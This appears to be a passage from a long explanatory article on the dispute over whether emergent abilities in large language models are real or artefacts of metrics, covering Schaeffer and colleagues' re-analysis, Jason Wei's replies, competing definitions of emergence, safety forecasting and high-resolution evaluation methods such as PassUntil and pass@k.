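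Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics (each task has one preferred metric). Many of the five were nonlinear or discontinuous, including exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures text overlap. Because a high emergence score only suggests emergence, they then checked tasks that people had labelled as emergent by hand. The labels came from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, in which Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks. These tasks showed emergence under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple-choice accuracy and exact match together accounted for more than 92% of cases.

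The formula and the hand labels sometimes conflict. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench paper gave a high breakthroughness score to a task on identifying chemical elements, but Wei and colleagues listed the same task among those that improve smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues use the task elsewhere in their paper as an example of a published emergent ability.

### How common the two metrics are

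The 92% figure needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. If most tasks use them, then most emergent tasks will too, even if the metric has nothing to do with emergence.

Two papers that filtered BIG-Bench for other purposes give an idea of how common multiple choice and exact match are across the benchmark. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) started with 212 tasks and removed those with several sub-tasks, few examples or no human results for comparison. Of the 67 that remained, 57 (85%) used one of these two metrics. (These are not the same 67 tasks as in Wei's list.) Ye and colleagues counted individual results instead of tasks, and 93% of them had multiple choice, exact match or ROUGE-L-Sum as the preferred metric.

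Both counts left out 42 of BIG-Bench's 212 tasks. These were the programmatic tasks, in which specially written code runs the test and often calculates the score itself. If none of these used either metric, and 85% of the others did, the share across the whole benchmark would be 68%. The real base rate is probably between 68% and 85%.

If each task on Wei's list counts once, "more than 92%" means at least 62 of the 67. A random selection of 67 BIG-Bench tasks would include about 57 that use these two metrics if the base rate is 85%, or about 46 if it is 68%. So emergent tasks seem to use these metrics more often, with between 5 and 16 more tasks than a random selection would have. That supports the metric explanation, but far less strongly than the 92% figure seems to.

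The finding that 34 or 35 of the 39 metrics showed no emergence is even weaker evidence that emergence depends on the metric. Two metrics cover most of the benchmark, and the other 37 cover perhaps 30 to 70 tasks between them, fewer than two each on average. Only about a third of all tasks were hand-labeled emergent, so many of these metrics would have no emergent task even if the choice of metric made no difference. Several also measure something other than ability, such as gender bias.

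Separating the effect of the metric from the effect of the task would require scoring every task under several metrics and comparing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often does use several metrics per task, and they take the absence of emergence under the other metrics as support for their argument. But Wei's list gives each task only one label and doesn't record whether the same task looked emergent under a second metric, so the 92% figure cannot separate the two effects.

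### Jumps by chance

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some apparent emergent abilities are due to chance. Anyone who examines enough curves will find a few that jump at random, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the total at roughly a million combinations.

Multiplying 220 tasks by 40 metrics and 10 model families gives 88,000 combinations, not a million. Even that is too high if only preferred metrics count, because BIG-Bench has about 40 of those in total, not 40 per task. With one metric per task, there are about 2,200 combinations.

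A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get 45 or more right about once in 90,000 attempts. This would happen about 11 times in a million independent attempts and about once in 88,000, but almost certainly not in 2,200.

Chance is a better explanation for jumps on short tests. On a test of 32 four-option questions, guessing gives 15 or more correct answers about once in 170 attempts. BIG-Bench's logical-arguments task, which Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, has only 32 questions. Short tests are common in BIG-Bench. At one stage of its filtering, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* had 127 tasks left, 53 of them with fewer than 150 examples. But guessing almost never produces a correct written answer, such as a sum, so multiple comparisons can explain very little of the improvement in arithmetic.

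### Jumps produced on purpose

For the remaining experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues chose computer vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities there. They trained families of image networks that improved gradually under ordinary metrics, then looked for metrics that would make the same networks appear to improve abruptly.

In the first of these experiments they used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image into a small set of numbers and then try to rebuild it. They trained them on CIFAR-100, a collection of small natural photographs. As the researchers gave the networks more numbers to store each image, the average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with a squared error below a cutoff c:

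reconstruction score = (number of images with squared error < c) / (number of images)

With c set to 0.003 or 0.004, the score stayed near zero for small networks and then rose steeply as network size increased. This is the same threshold effect as in multiple-choice accuracy.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. When the researchers gave credit only if the network classified every character in a sequence correctly (three characters in the plotted example), the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

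They did the same with LeNet, a small image classifier, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, counting a set of digits as correct only if the network classified every digit in it correctly. The paper's text describes sets of one to five digits, but the plotted jumps are for sets of 6, 8 and 10, where the effect is stronger. With ten digits, networks that classify 80%, 90% and 99% of single images correctly would score 11%, 35% and 90%. The curve looked most like a jump when the researchers also plotted only a few network sizes.

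In a 2024 interview with AIhub, Miranda compared the vision work to an interventional experiment, in which researchers change one thing and observe the effect. The comparison is fair because the networks were the same under both metrics, so the new metric caused the jump.

The experiment does not show what caused the jumps in language models. The researchers knew that the image networks improved gradually, because they had already plotted the smooth curves. They also searched for cutoffs and set sizes that would give the shape they wanted. For a language task, it is disputed whether the underlying ability improves gradually. The resemblance between a vision curve and a published language curve shows that the metric could have produced the language curve, but a real change in the model could also have produced it, and the two curves might look just as similar.

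### Wei's counterexamples

Jason Wei replied on his blog in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a different metric but argues that others do not. Two of his examples come from BIG-Bench itself.

On a task of transliterating text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a system for writing down speech sounds, the loss itself has a large kink where LaMDA's score jumps. The kink breaks the earlier trend and would have been hard to predict. This is the most direct challenge to the 2023 explanation, because scoring by exact match can't have created a kink in the loss.

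Something other than a sudden change in ability might still have caused the kink. LaMDA's score began to rise once the models passed roughly 27 billion parameters, and the amount of training text also increased around that size, according to the table of models that Wei and colleagues published. Google trained the LaMDA models from 1.1 to 29 billion parameters on 132 to 142 billion tokens each, the 69-billion model on 292 billion, and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. Plotting the scores against training compute accounts for the extra text, but a change in the balance between model size and data could still bend the curve. GPT-3 doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI trained all eight sizes on 300 billion tokens each.

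Wei also cites BIG-Bench tasks on which performance jumps at the same scale under every available metric. These metrics include BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. Berti and colleagues list phonetic transliteration, modified arithmetic and the chemical-elements task among these tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain in an appendix why they count BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum as sharp metrics. In simulations, a small rise in the per-token error rate, such as from 5% to 10%, made ROUGE-L-Sum fall steeply. BLEU takes the fractions of single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that match the reference and calculates their geometric mean, so the score is zero if any fraction is zero. A perfect three-word answer therefore scores zero, because it contains no four-word run.

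On longer answers, though, BLEU should be much gentler than exact match. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the four fractions are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and BLEU is about p^2.5. For a ten-word answer, the two metrics would compare like this:

| Share of words correct | BLEU (approximate) | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 28% | 0.6% |
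| 90% | 77% | 35% |

If the metric were the only cause of the jump, BLEU should start to rise in smaller models than exact match does. How much smaller depends on how fast the loss falls as models grow. With the exponent of −0.3 from the worked example, BLEU would reach any given score in models about 100 times smaller than exact match would. With −0.93, the exponent implied by GPT-3's addition scores, they would be about 4.4 times smaller. Either difference would be visible in a family with as many sizes as LaMDA, so a rise at the same scale under both metrics would be evidence against a purely metric-based explanation, at least for long answers. However, Wei judged the match by eye, and on short answers BLEU can be almost as strict as exact match.

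Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. He doubts that any change of metric would make these curves smooth or predictable. Exact match can't produce such a dip if the probability of each correct token rises steadily, because the chance that all of them are correct then rises too. Multiple-choice accuracy could still dip, since a wrong option may gain probability faster than the correct one for a while. The underlying probabilities could also fall and then rise gradually, which would make the reversal hard to predict but not sharp.

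His last example is chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It makes small models less accurate and large models much more accurate. This doesn't require a jump, because accuracy with and without the prompting can rise smoothly at different rates, so that the two curves cross. Wei attributes the pattern to small models being unable to sustain a long chain of reasoning without errors that throw off the rest, whereas larger models reason more reliably.

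### Coverage and conceded limits

The 2023 paper directly re-scored only a small part of the evidence for emergent abilities, namely answers to two arithmetic tasks and three BIG-Bench tasks. Wei lists 137 abilities: 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 42 emerged only with PaLM.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't query PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which were private at the time of their analysis. They argue that science suffers when companies withhold models and their outputs. They say only that some previously claimed abilities "appear to be mirages".

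Schaeffer and colleagues worded their conclusion more carefully in the published version than in the preprint of May 2023. In the preprint, they headed a caption with the claim that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics", and concluded below it that the abilities did not come from fundamental changes in the models. In the published version, they kept the heading but concluded that the choice of metric can explain the observations without any fundamental change in the models. The later conclusion fits the experiments better. Schaeffer put the point more strongly to Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

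Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and that people may not value a model more with each small improvement. Someone who needs a correct sum might have no use for one that is nearly correct. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether human judgements of quality have such thresholds.

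## The dispute over which metric counts

In his May 2023 reply, Wei also argues that a jump can matter even where a different metric removes it, because for many tasks the strict metric measures what people want from the model.

### Credit for near misses

Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei grants that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is. But he sees little use in giving the closer answer more credit when the question is whether a model can add, and he thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. The choice of metric also matters because researchers develop their models to do well on benchmarks.

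He is right that the rule is arbitrary. If the correct answer is 200, token edit distance ranks 900 above 199 because 900 has one wrong digit and 199 has three, even though 199 is off by only 1 and 900 is off by 700. Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance to test their theory about per-token errors, not to grade arithmetic.

Koyejo and Miranda, who co-wrote the 2023 re-analysis, have also defended partial credit on its own merits. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo described asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. Miranda told AIhub that a high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because one mistake doesn't mean the student can't do maths. But a teacher can usually check the student's working, while edit distance compares only the final digits and so can't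 distinguish a forgotten carry from a partly lucky guess.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a related objection to the Brier score, which can improve merely because a model becomes less overconfident. It argues that a metric for multiple-choice questions should reflect the ability to tell correct options from incorrect ones.

The 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't depend on whether anyone wants nearly correct sums. They say that a task and a metric are separate choices. Two-digit multiplication is a task, and exact match is one way to score it. With the task and the model family fixed, a researcher can choose one metric that produces a jump and another that removes it. A claim that GPT-3 abruptly learned to multiply is about the model, so it shouldn't rest on a single scoring rule. For the claim that GPT-3 abruptly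 became useful as a calculator, exact match is the right evidence and edit distance is irrelevant.

The two positions are therefore more compatible than the titles suggest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, makes this point in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer* (2024), noting that the 2023 paper never disputed the practical importance of all-or-nothing metrics and that the 2022 paper had already warned that such metrics "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

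In *Compass and certificate*, a 2026 essay on benchmarks in general, Koyejo distinguishes between using a score to guide development and using it to certify that a system is ready. To guide development, a score only has to show reliably whether a system is improving, but to certify a system, the value of the score itself has to be meaningful. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, even though they poorly predicted how accurate each would be on new images.

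The essay's distinction is useful here, though the essay isn't about emergence. A team testing two training methods on small models can't compare the methods by exact match if every model scores zero, but log-probabilities may show a difference. A company that wants a model to do its accounts needs to know how often the totals are right.

### Surrogate metrics and Li's objection

Wei does not object to smooth metrics as such. He says a surrogate metric would be very significant if it let people predict the metric they care about more. To test this, he suggests measuring loss and accuracy on a set of small models, predicting the loss of a large model, and then converting that loss into an exact-match score. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. Forecasting trials can test whether it does.

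CSET adds that researchers chose the smooth metrics after seeing the jumps. It is much easier to find a metric that straightens a known curve than to choose that metric in advance. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have predicted the result, but less fair if it implies that the metrics were invented for this purpose, since the Brier score dates from 1950 and BIG-Bench already used it. A better test would be to keep the same metrics and see whether later models also improve smoothly under them.

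Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a different objection. She told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, she said, the abilities are "still unpredictable".

The paper partly answers the question of which metrics. Its formula implies that exact match will rise more steeply than edit distance, and that longer answers will delay the rise. But the formula can't be used to predict the model size at which the rise will come unless someone already knows how the loss on that task falls with scale. It also doesn't help with multiple-choice accuracy, because that curve depends on how far the model scores the correct option above or below the others on each question. Li's objection therefore still holds for predicting when the rise will come, which matters most to anyone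 planning the next model.

The explanation may not extend to every ability. Slides from Stanford's ReFORM reading group, from March 2026, point out that many abilities we care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities. They add that abrupt changes are common in mathematics, even without a misleading score. For example, as a random network gains links, it goes from almost certainly containing no large group of points that are all linked to one another to almost certainly containing one. Each added link is a small change, but whether such a group exists is a natural yes-or-no question.

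### The logarithmic axis and the missing models

Wei also answered objections to how the 2022 results were plotted. Some critics had argued that the curves would look smooth on a linear horizontal axis instead of a logarithmic one. He redrew the arithmetic plot and found that the spike between the 7 and 13 billion parameter models was still there, though harder to read. He argued that the logarithmic axis was appropriate because developers increase model size by multiples. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times the last, and LaMDA's sizes roughly doubled.

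The redrawn plot supports a weaker claim than the original, because on a linear axis GPT-3's climb from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition is less steep than the small rise before it.

Other critics asked why anyone should expect a straight line on a plot with only one logarithmic axis. Wei agreed that using two makes sense. Accuracy is often zero, which has no logarithm, so he plotted the error rate instead and reported that the curve kept its shape.

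However, the error rate hides early progress. The earlier worked example, with five-token answers and a loss that halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, shows how much:

| Parameters | Exact match | Logarithm of accuracy (base 10) | Logarithm of error rate (base 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 0.005% | −4.3 | −0.00002 |
| 1 billion | 0.7% | −2.2 | −0.003 |
| 10 billion | 8% | −1.1 | −0.04 |
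| 100 billion | 28% | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 1 trillion | 53% | −0.3 | −0.33 |

The last column is nearly flat at first and then drops, as Wei found. The column for accuracy has no flat stretch, and its largest improvement comes between the two smallest models. So plotting accuracy on the second logarithmic axis does remove the apparent jump in this example. But such low accuracies are hard to measure. At 0.005%, a test would need about 20,000 questions to produce one correct answer on average.

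The remaining objection was that too few models had been tested. It seems unlikely that a model with 1,000,000 parameters would score 50% and one with 1,000,001 would score 90%, so with enough model sizes, any curve should look continuous. Wei called this reasonable in theory but replied that nobody trains models at such fine intervals in practice. He added that even a smooth curve could be flat up to some size and then rise, so extrapolating from the flat part would still give the wrong answer.

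In this reply, Wei dropped the claim that emergence is sharp but kept the claim that it is unpredictable. He also conceded that most tasks trivially meet his definition, since a model with one or two parameters can't do anything. The researcher Tal Linzen had suggested specifying a minimum model size for the comparison.

Wei ends by saying that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that other behaviours can't be predicted even from models trained with half the compute. He doesn't name any of those behaviours. The contrast may be partly due to the metric, because his predictable example is measured by loss and the jumps in the dispute are mostly in accuracy.

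### What "emergent" means

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. People have used it for three things that can occur separately: a curve that bends sharply, an ability that nobody managed to forecast, and a reorganisation inside the network.

Miranda gives the example of uranium, which can be made into a bomb only with enough atoms. The change is very sharp, but physicists can calculate the critical mass in advance. The wording of the 2022 definition also covers gradual growth. CSET observes that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, and that these came from many small improvements. The abilities were absent at the small scale and present at the large one, but Wei and colleagues clearly didn't mean to count such cases.

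Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for changes inside the network. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. For example, fluid dynamics can describe flowing water through bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt.

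For Krakauer and colleagues, an abrupt gain in performance isn't enough to show emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the final control loop, and then work perfectly, but they wouldn't call that emergence. To establish emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find compact internal variables that produce the ability. Krakauer and colleagues are especially demanding about language models because training adjusts every parameter using a vast amount of human text, so some of what looks like a spontaneous ability may already have been in the text.

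One of the possible examples that Krakauer and colleagues give involves no change of scale. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. That would be the kind of compact description that Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

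Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also objects to definitions based on the shape of a curve, but reaches a more confident conclusion. If people had only ever built very large models, the 2022 definition couldn't apply, because there would be no small models to compare them with, yet the large models would have the same abilities. Havlík considers an ability emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and can't be derived from the behaviour of individual neurons, so the only way to find out what the network will be able to do is to train it. On this view, changing the metric doesn't change whether an ability is emergent.

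But this sense makes every ability of a neural network emergent, including those that improve steadily and that people forecast correctly. CSET also accepts it, and says that emergence is then the rule in deep learning. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict which abilities the next model will have. Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They require that a compact description of the ability exists, and failing to derive the ability from the neurons doesn't show that.

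The 2023 experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear sharply, not whether they can be forecast. They provide very little evidence about internal reorganisation because they examined only outputs and scores. A network could reorganise gradually while its outputs improved smoothly, and Krakauer and colleagues might still call that emergence. A smooth curve therefore can't rule out the "fundamental changes" that the 2023 abstract contrasts with the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still treats the question of which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism as open.

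### Whether a dangerous ability would come with a warning

The question matters for safety because an ability that appears without warning could be dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues mention this concern in their introduction. In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of unpredictable models with "emergent capabilities".

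Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a press account of the preprint, concluded from the result that we needn't fear stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). "If it emerges, we should be able to see it coming," Schaeffer said. According to CSET, the House Science Committee later wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the 2022 paper.

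Both statements go further than the published paper, which does not rule out real emergent abilities. The press account also reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth. A low emergence score doesn't establish such growth, because a model family whose results merely fluctuate would also get a low score. Schaeffer was more cautious in Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), saying that the jury was "definitely still out". He thought the main lesson was that anyone predicting a model's abilities has to consider how the model changes, the metric, and the amount of test data together.

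Suppose that causing some harm requires a model to complete 20 steps, all of them correctly, and that the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Success rate on each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on the whole task | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If the harm comes only from the finished task, the second row is the one that matters. If one model succeeds on 80% of steps and its successor on 95%, the chance of completing the task rises from 1% to 36%. Plotting a smooth metric doesn't make the danger grow more slowly. Wei's argument for exact match therefore holds here for the size of the harm.

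The smooth metric can still help developers estimate when a model will start to succeed at a harmful task. Developers who tracked the individual steps would see them improve while the model still failed the whole task almost every time. That would give them time to add safeguards or delay the next model. On this reading, the 2023 result is good for safety even though the jump in harm is real.

But this only works if someone knows the steps and can test them. Barak had doubted that we can break a complex task into parts before anyone has solved it, and CSET gives an example where this would be hard. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had groups of people spend hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with the help of a language model. The models of the time didn't seem to help. It isn't obvious what continuous metric RAND could have used to predict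 how much larger a model must be before it does.

Exact match may also understate danger. In the first column of the table, a model completes the task only 1% of the time, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 69% chance of at least one success. A person with some expertise could also repair a plan that is mostly right. A nearly correct sum may be useless to a bookkeeper, as Wei says, but a nearly correct plan for an attack can still be dangerous, so partial credit is worth measuring in its own right for risks of this kind.

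Developers look for precursor abilities, easier skills that they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how this could fail. The dangerous ability might follow the precursor too quickly for anyone to act, arrive at the same time, or appear without it. A smooth curve for the precursor doesn't rule out any of these. Thorough testing could still catch some abilities that people might misuse, even if they appeared suddenly, but the warning would come from testing the finished model.

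*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that less predictable improvements require wider safety margins. It finds that ordinary scaling has tended not to produce sudden, large jumps in general capabilities on sufficiently broad benchmarks. This finding offers some reassurance about a model improving at everything at once, but less about a single dangerous skill, because an average over many tasks can rise smoothly while individual tasks jump.

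The case for caution has always rested partly on evidence other than scaling curves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which uses unexpected capabilities as an argument for regulating the most advanced models, also cites improvements that people make after a model's release and abilities that users discover before the developer does. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, made existing models much better at maths without any further training. The 2023 re-analysis dealt with abilities that already had tests, and changing the metric can't help anyone foresee an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

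## Larger test sets and repeated sampling

Schaeffer and colleagues gave small test sets as a secondary cause of apparent jumps, because they miss the rare successes of small models. This point applies even if exact match is the right metric, as Wei argues, because larger test sets measure exact match more precisely without replacing it.

### Rare successes on short tests

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in performance it can detect, roughly one divided by the number of questions. On a 100-question test, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. In the earlier example with five-token answers, the three smallest models had true exact-match rates of 0.005%, 0.7% and 8%.

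| True rate of correct answers | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0047% | 99.5% | about 64,000 |
| 0.7% | 50% | about 430 |
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |

A score of zero is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that gets 100 out of 100 questions wrong could still have a true success rate as high as 3%.

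The low resolution of a small test set is a bigger problem for exact match than for partial credit. On fifty sums with five-digit answers, the two smallest models would probably both score zero by exact match, but they would get about 34 and 92 of the 250 digits right.

A larger test set helps with forecasting, though it barely changes the usual plot, where 0.0047% and 0.7% both look like zero on an axis that runs to 100%. In the worked example, the negative logarithm of the exact-match rate halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, from 10 to 5 between the first two models. Someone who had measured those two rates and knew the shape of the curve could forecast the trillion-parameter model's 53% without using the loss.

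A rough estimate of the smallest model's tiny accuracy is enough for the forecast. On 64,000 questions, that model would get about three right on average, and between one and six about nine times in ten. One correct answer would give a forecast of 63%, and six would give 46%.

### The enlarged arithmetic tests

Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions for their two GPT-3 tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On the larger tests, all four models, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy improved with model size.

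A model that guessed digits at random would also show a geometric fall in accuracy with answer length, since each extra digit would divide its success rate by ten. The roughly geometric fall is therefore not strong evidence of skill. The chance rate also depends on which digits are guessed. Two four-digit numbers add up to at most 19,998, so any five-digit answer starts with 1. A model that had learned only this and guessed the other four digits would be right 0.01% of the time. That is ten times the rate for five random digits and about twice the rate of the smallest model in the worked example. The improvement with model size is better evidence that the small models had learned something about arithmetic.

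The number of possible questions is also limited. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, so nobody can write 64,000 different questions that multiply two such numbers. Repeating a question at temperature 0 produces the same answer, so researchers who need more data have to sample many random answers to each question.

### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They agree with the 2023 re-analysis about resolution but disagree about metrics, since a different metric can't explain why exact match itself rises suddenly, and exact match is what they want to predict.

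Their method, PassUntil, draws an answer at random, checks it, and repeats until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. When r is 1, a first success on the 4,000th attempt gives an estimate of 0.025%. Sampling stops after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the task, so the resolution is high but finite.

An alternative to sampling is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer, but Hu and colleagues point out that many problems have several correct solutions, and that a model can write even a single solution in different ways. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer can encode "123" as one, two or three tokens.

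The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable, but with so few successes it is too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, because occasional early successes pull the average up. Stopping at the second gives about 0.2%. The overestimate is proportionally larger when successes are rarer, so it could make small models look better than they are. Stopping at the second success and estimating the rate as 1/(K − 1) would remove the bias.

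For their main experiment, the researchers trained two series of seven models each, from about 36 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on a mixture of code and other text. In each series, they then used the six smaller models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the pass rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers used three tasks. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a program is correct if it passes every automatic test. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a row of emojis, and in Date Understanding it has to work out a date. These two tasks come from BIG-Bench, and the researchers kept only 41 Emoji Movie questions and 47 Date Understanding questions.

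The pass rates fitted the curve implied by the 2023 formula:

pass rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants for each task. Plotting log(−log(pass rate)) against log N turns this curve into a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. The researchers fitted the curve once to the average pass rate and once to each question separately.

| Task and model series | Measured pass rate at 2.4 billion | Error of forecast from the average | Error of forecast from separate questions |
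| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the measured rate. The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best of four results, and the same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used in the fit, so the forecasts didn't extrapolate far. They are still useful evidence, because all of these models could easily have scored zero on a conventional test of Emoji Movie.

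Fitting a separate curve to each question helps because the questions differ so much in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. Averaging the two hides the progress on the harder one. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers also used the models' loss on the correct answer, so the 0.05% figure doesn't come from repeated sampling alone.

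### Abilities that grow faster than the curve

Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require copying an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, such as writing the date 2015-10-22 as "!10!22!2015!". On five of the eight, performance improved faster than the curve predicts. The exponent α, which is constant in an ordinary scaling law, seemed to grow with model size. The researchers call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

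A common explanation for emergent abilities is that a task requires several steps to all succeed. The researchers proved that this can't cause the acceleration they observed. If the success rate on each step follows the scaling law, the success rate on the whole task grows at a slowing pace, because the easy steps soon stop improving and the hardest step limits the overall rate. Exact match on a multi-step task can still appear to jump on an ordinary plot, but it doesn't improve faster than the scaling law predicts.

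They suggest instead that a network may contain two or more internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one overtakes a worse one as the network grows. Suppose a crude mechanism improves slowly with scale and a good one improves fast:

| Parameters | Pass rate of the crude mechanism | Pass rate of the good mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 1 billion | 2% | 5% |
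| 10 billion | 9% | 74% |

Each mechanism follows the formula exactly, with α at 0.2 for the crude one and 1 for the good one. But below about 400 million parameters, nearly all successes come from the crude mechanism. A forecast based only on models below that size would give the 10-billion-parameter model a 9% success rate, when its true rate is 74%. More attempts wouldn't help much, because at 100 million parameters the good mechanism would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts.

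This explanation is only a hypothesis. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better than a curve with one, but it also has more adjustable constants. The researchers call their test superficial, and they fitted these curves only after seeing all the results. They had 20 questions per task and at most seven model sizes. Even so, the five tasks suggest that measuring at high resolution can turn a jump into a gradual rise without making the rise predictable.

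### What a few attempts can reveal

Later research on repeated sampling has mostly studied a related quantity, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula relating HumanEval pass rates to both training compute and number of attempts. They found that failures declined faster with extra attempts in models trained with more compute. A curve of pass@100 against scale can therefore differ from the usual single-attempt curve in steepness as well as position.

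A few very hard questions can dominate results when k, the number of attempts per question, is large. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models on 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Average performance across the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because some problems had extremely low success rates.

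The resolution limit also affects their analysis. With 1,000 attempts per problem, researchers can't tell a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. But they know how many problems had no successes, so they can fit a smooth distribution of difficulty that puts the right share of problems in the range too low to measure. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated the power law's exponent as accurately as the standard method did with 100 to 10,000 times as many samples.

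Several of the same researchers soon found a flaw in this approach. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that the earlier fitting procedure made problems look harder than they were, so it underestimated success at large k. The more common method, a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. The researchers instead fitted the raw counts of successes and failures, and used most of their attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem, which were too few to check success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

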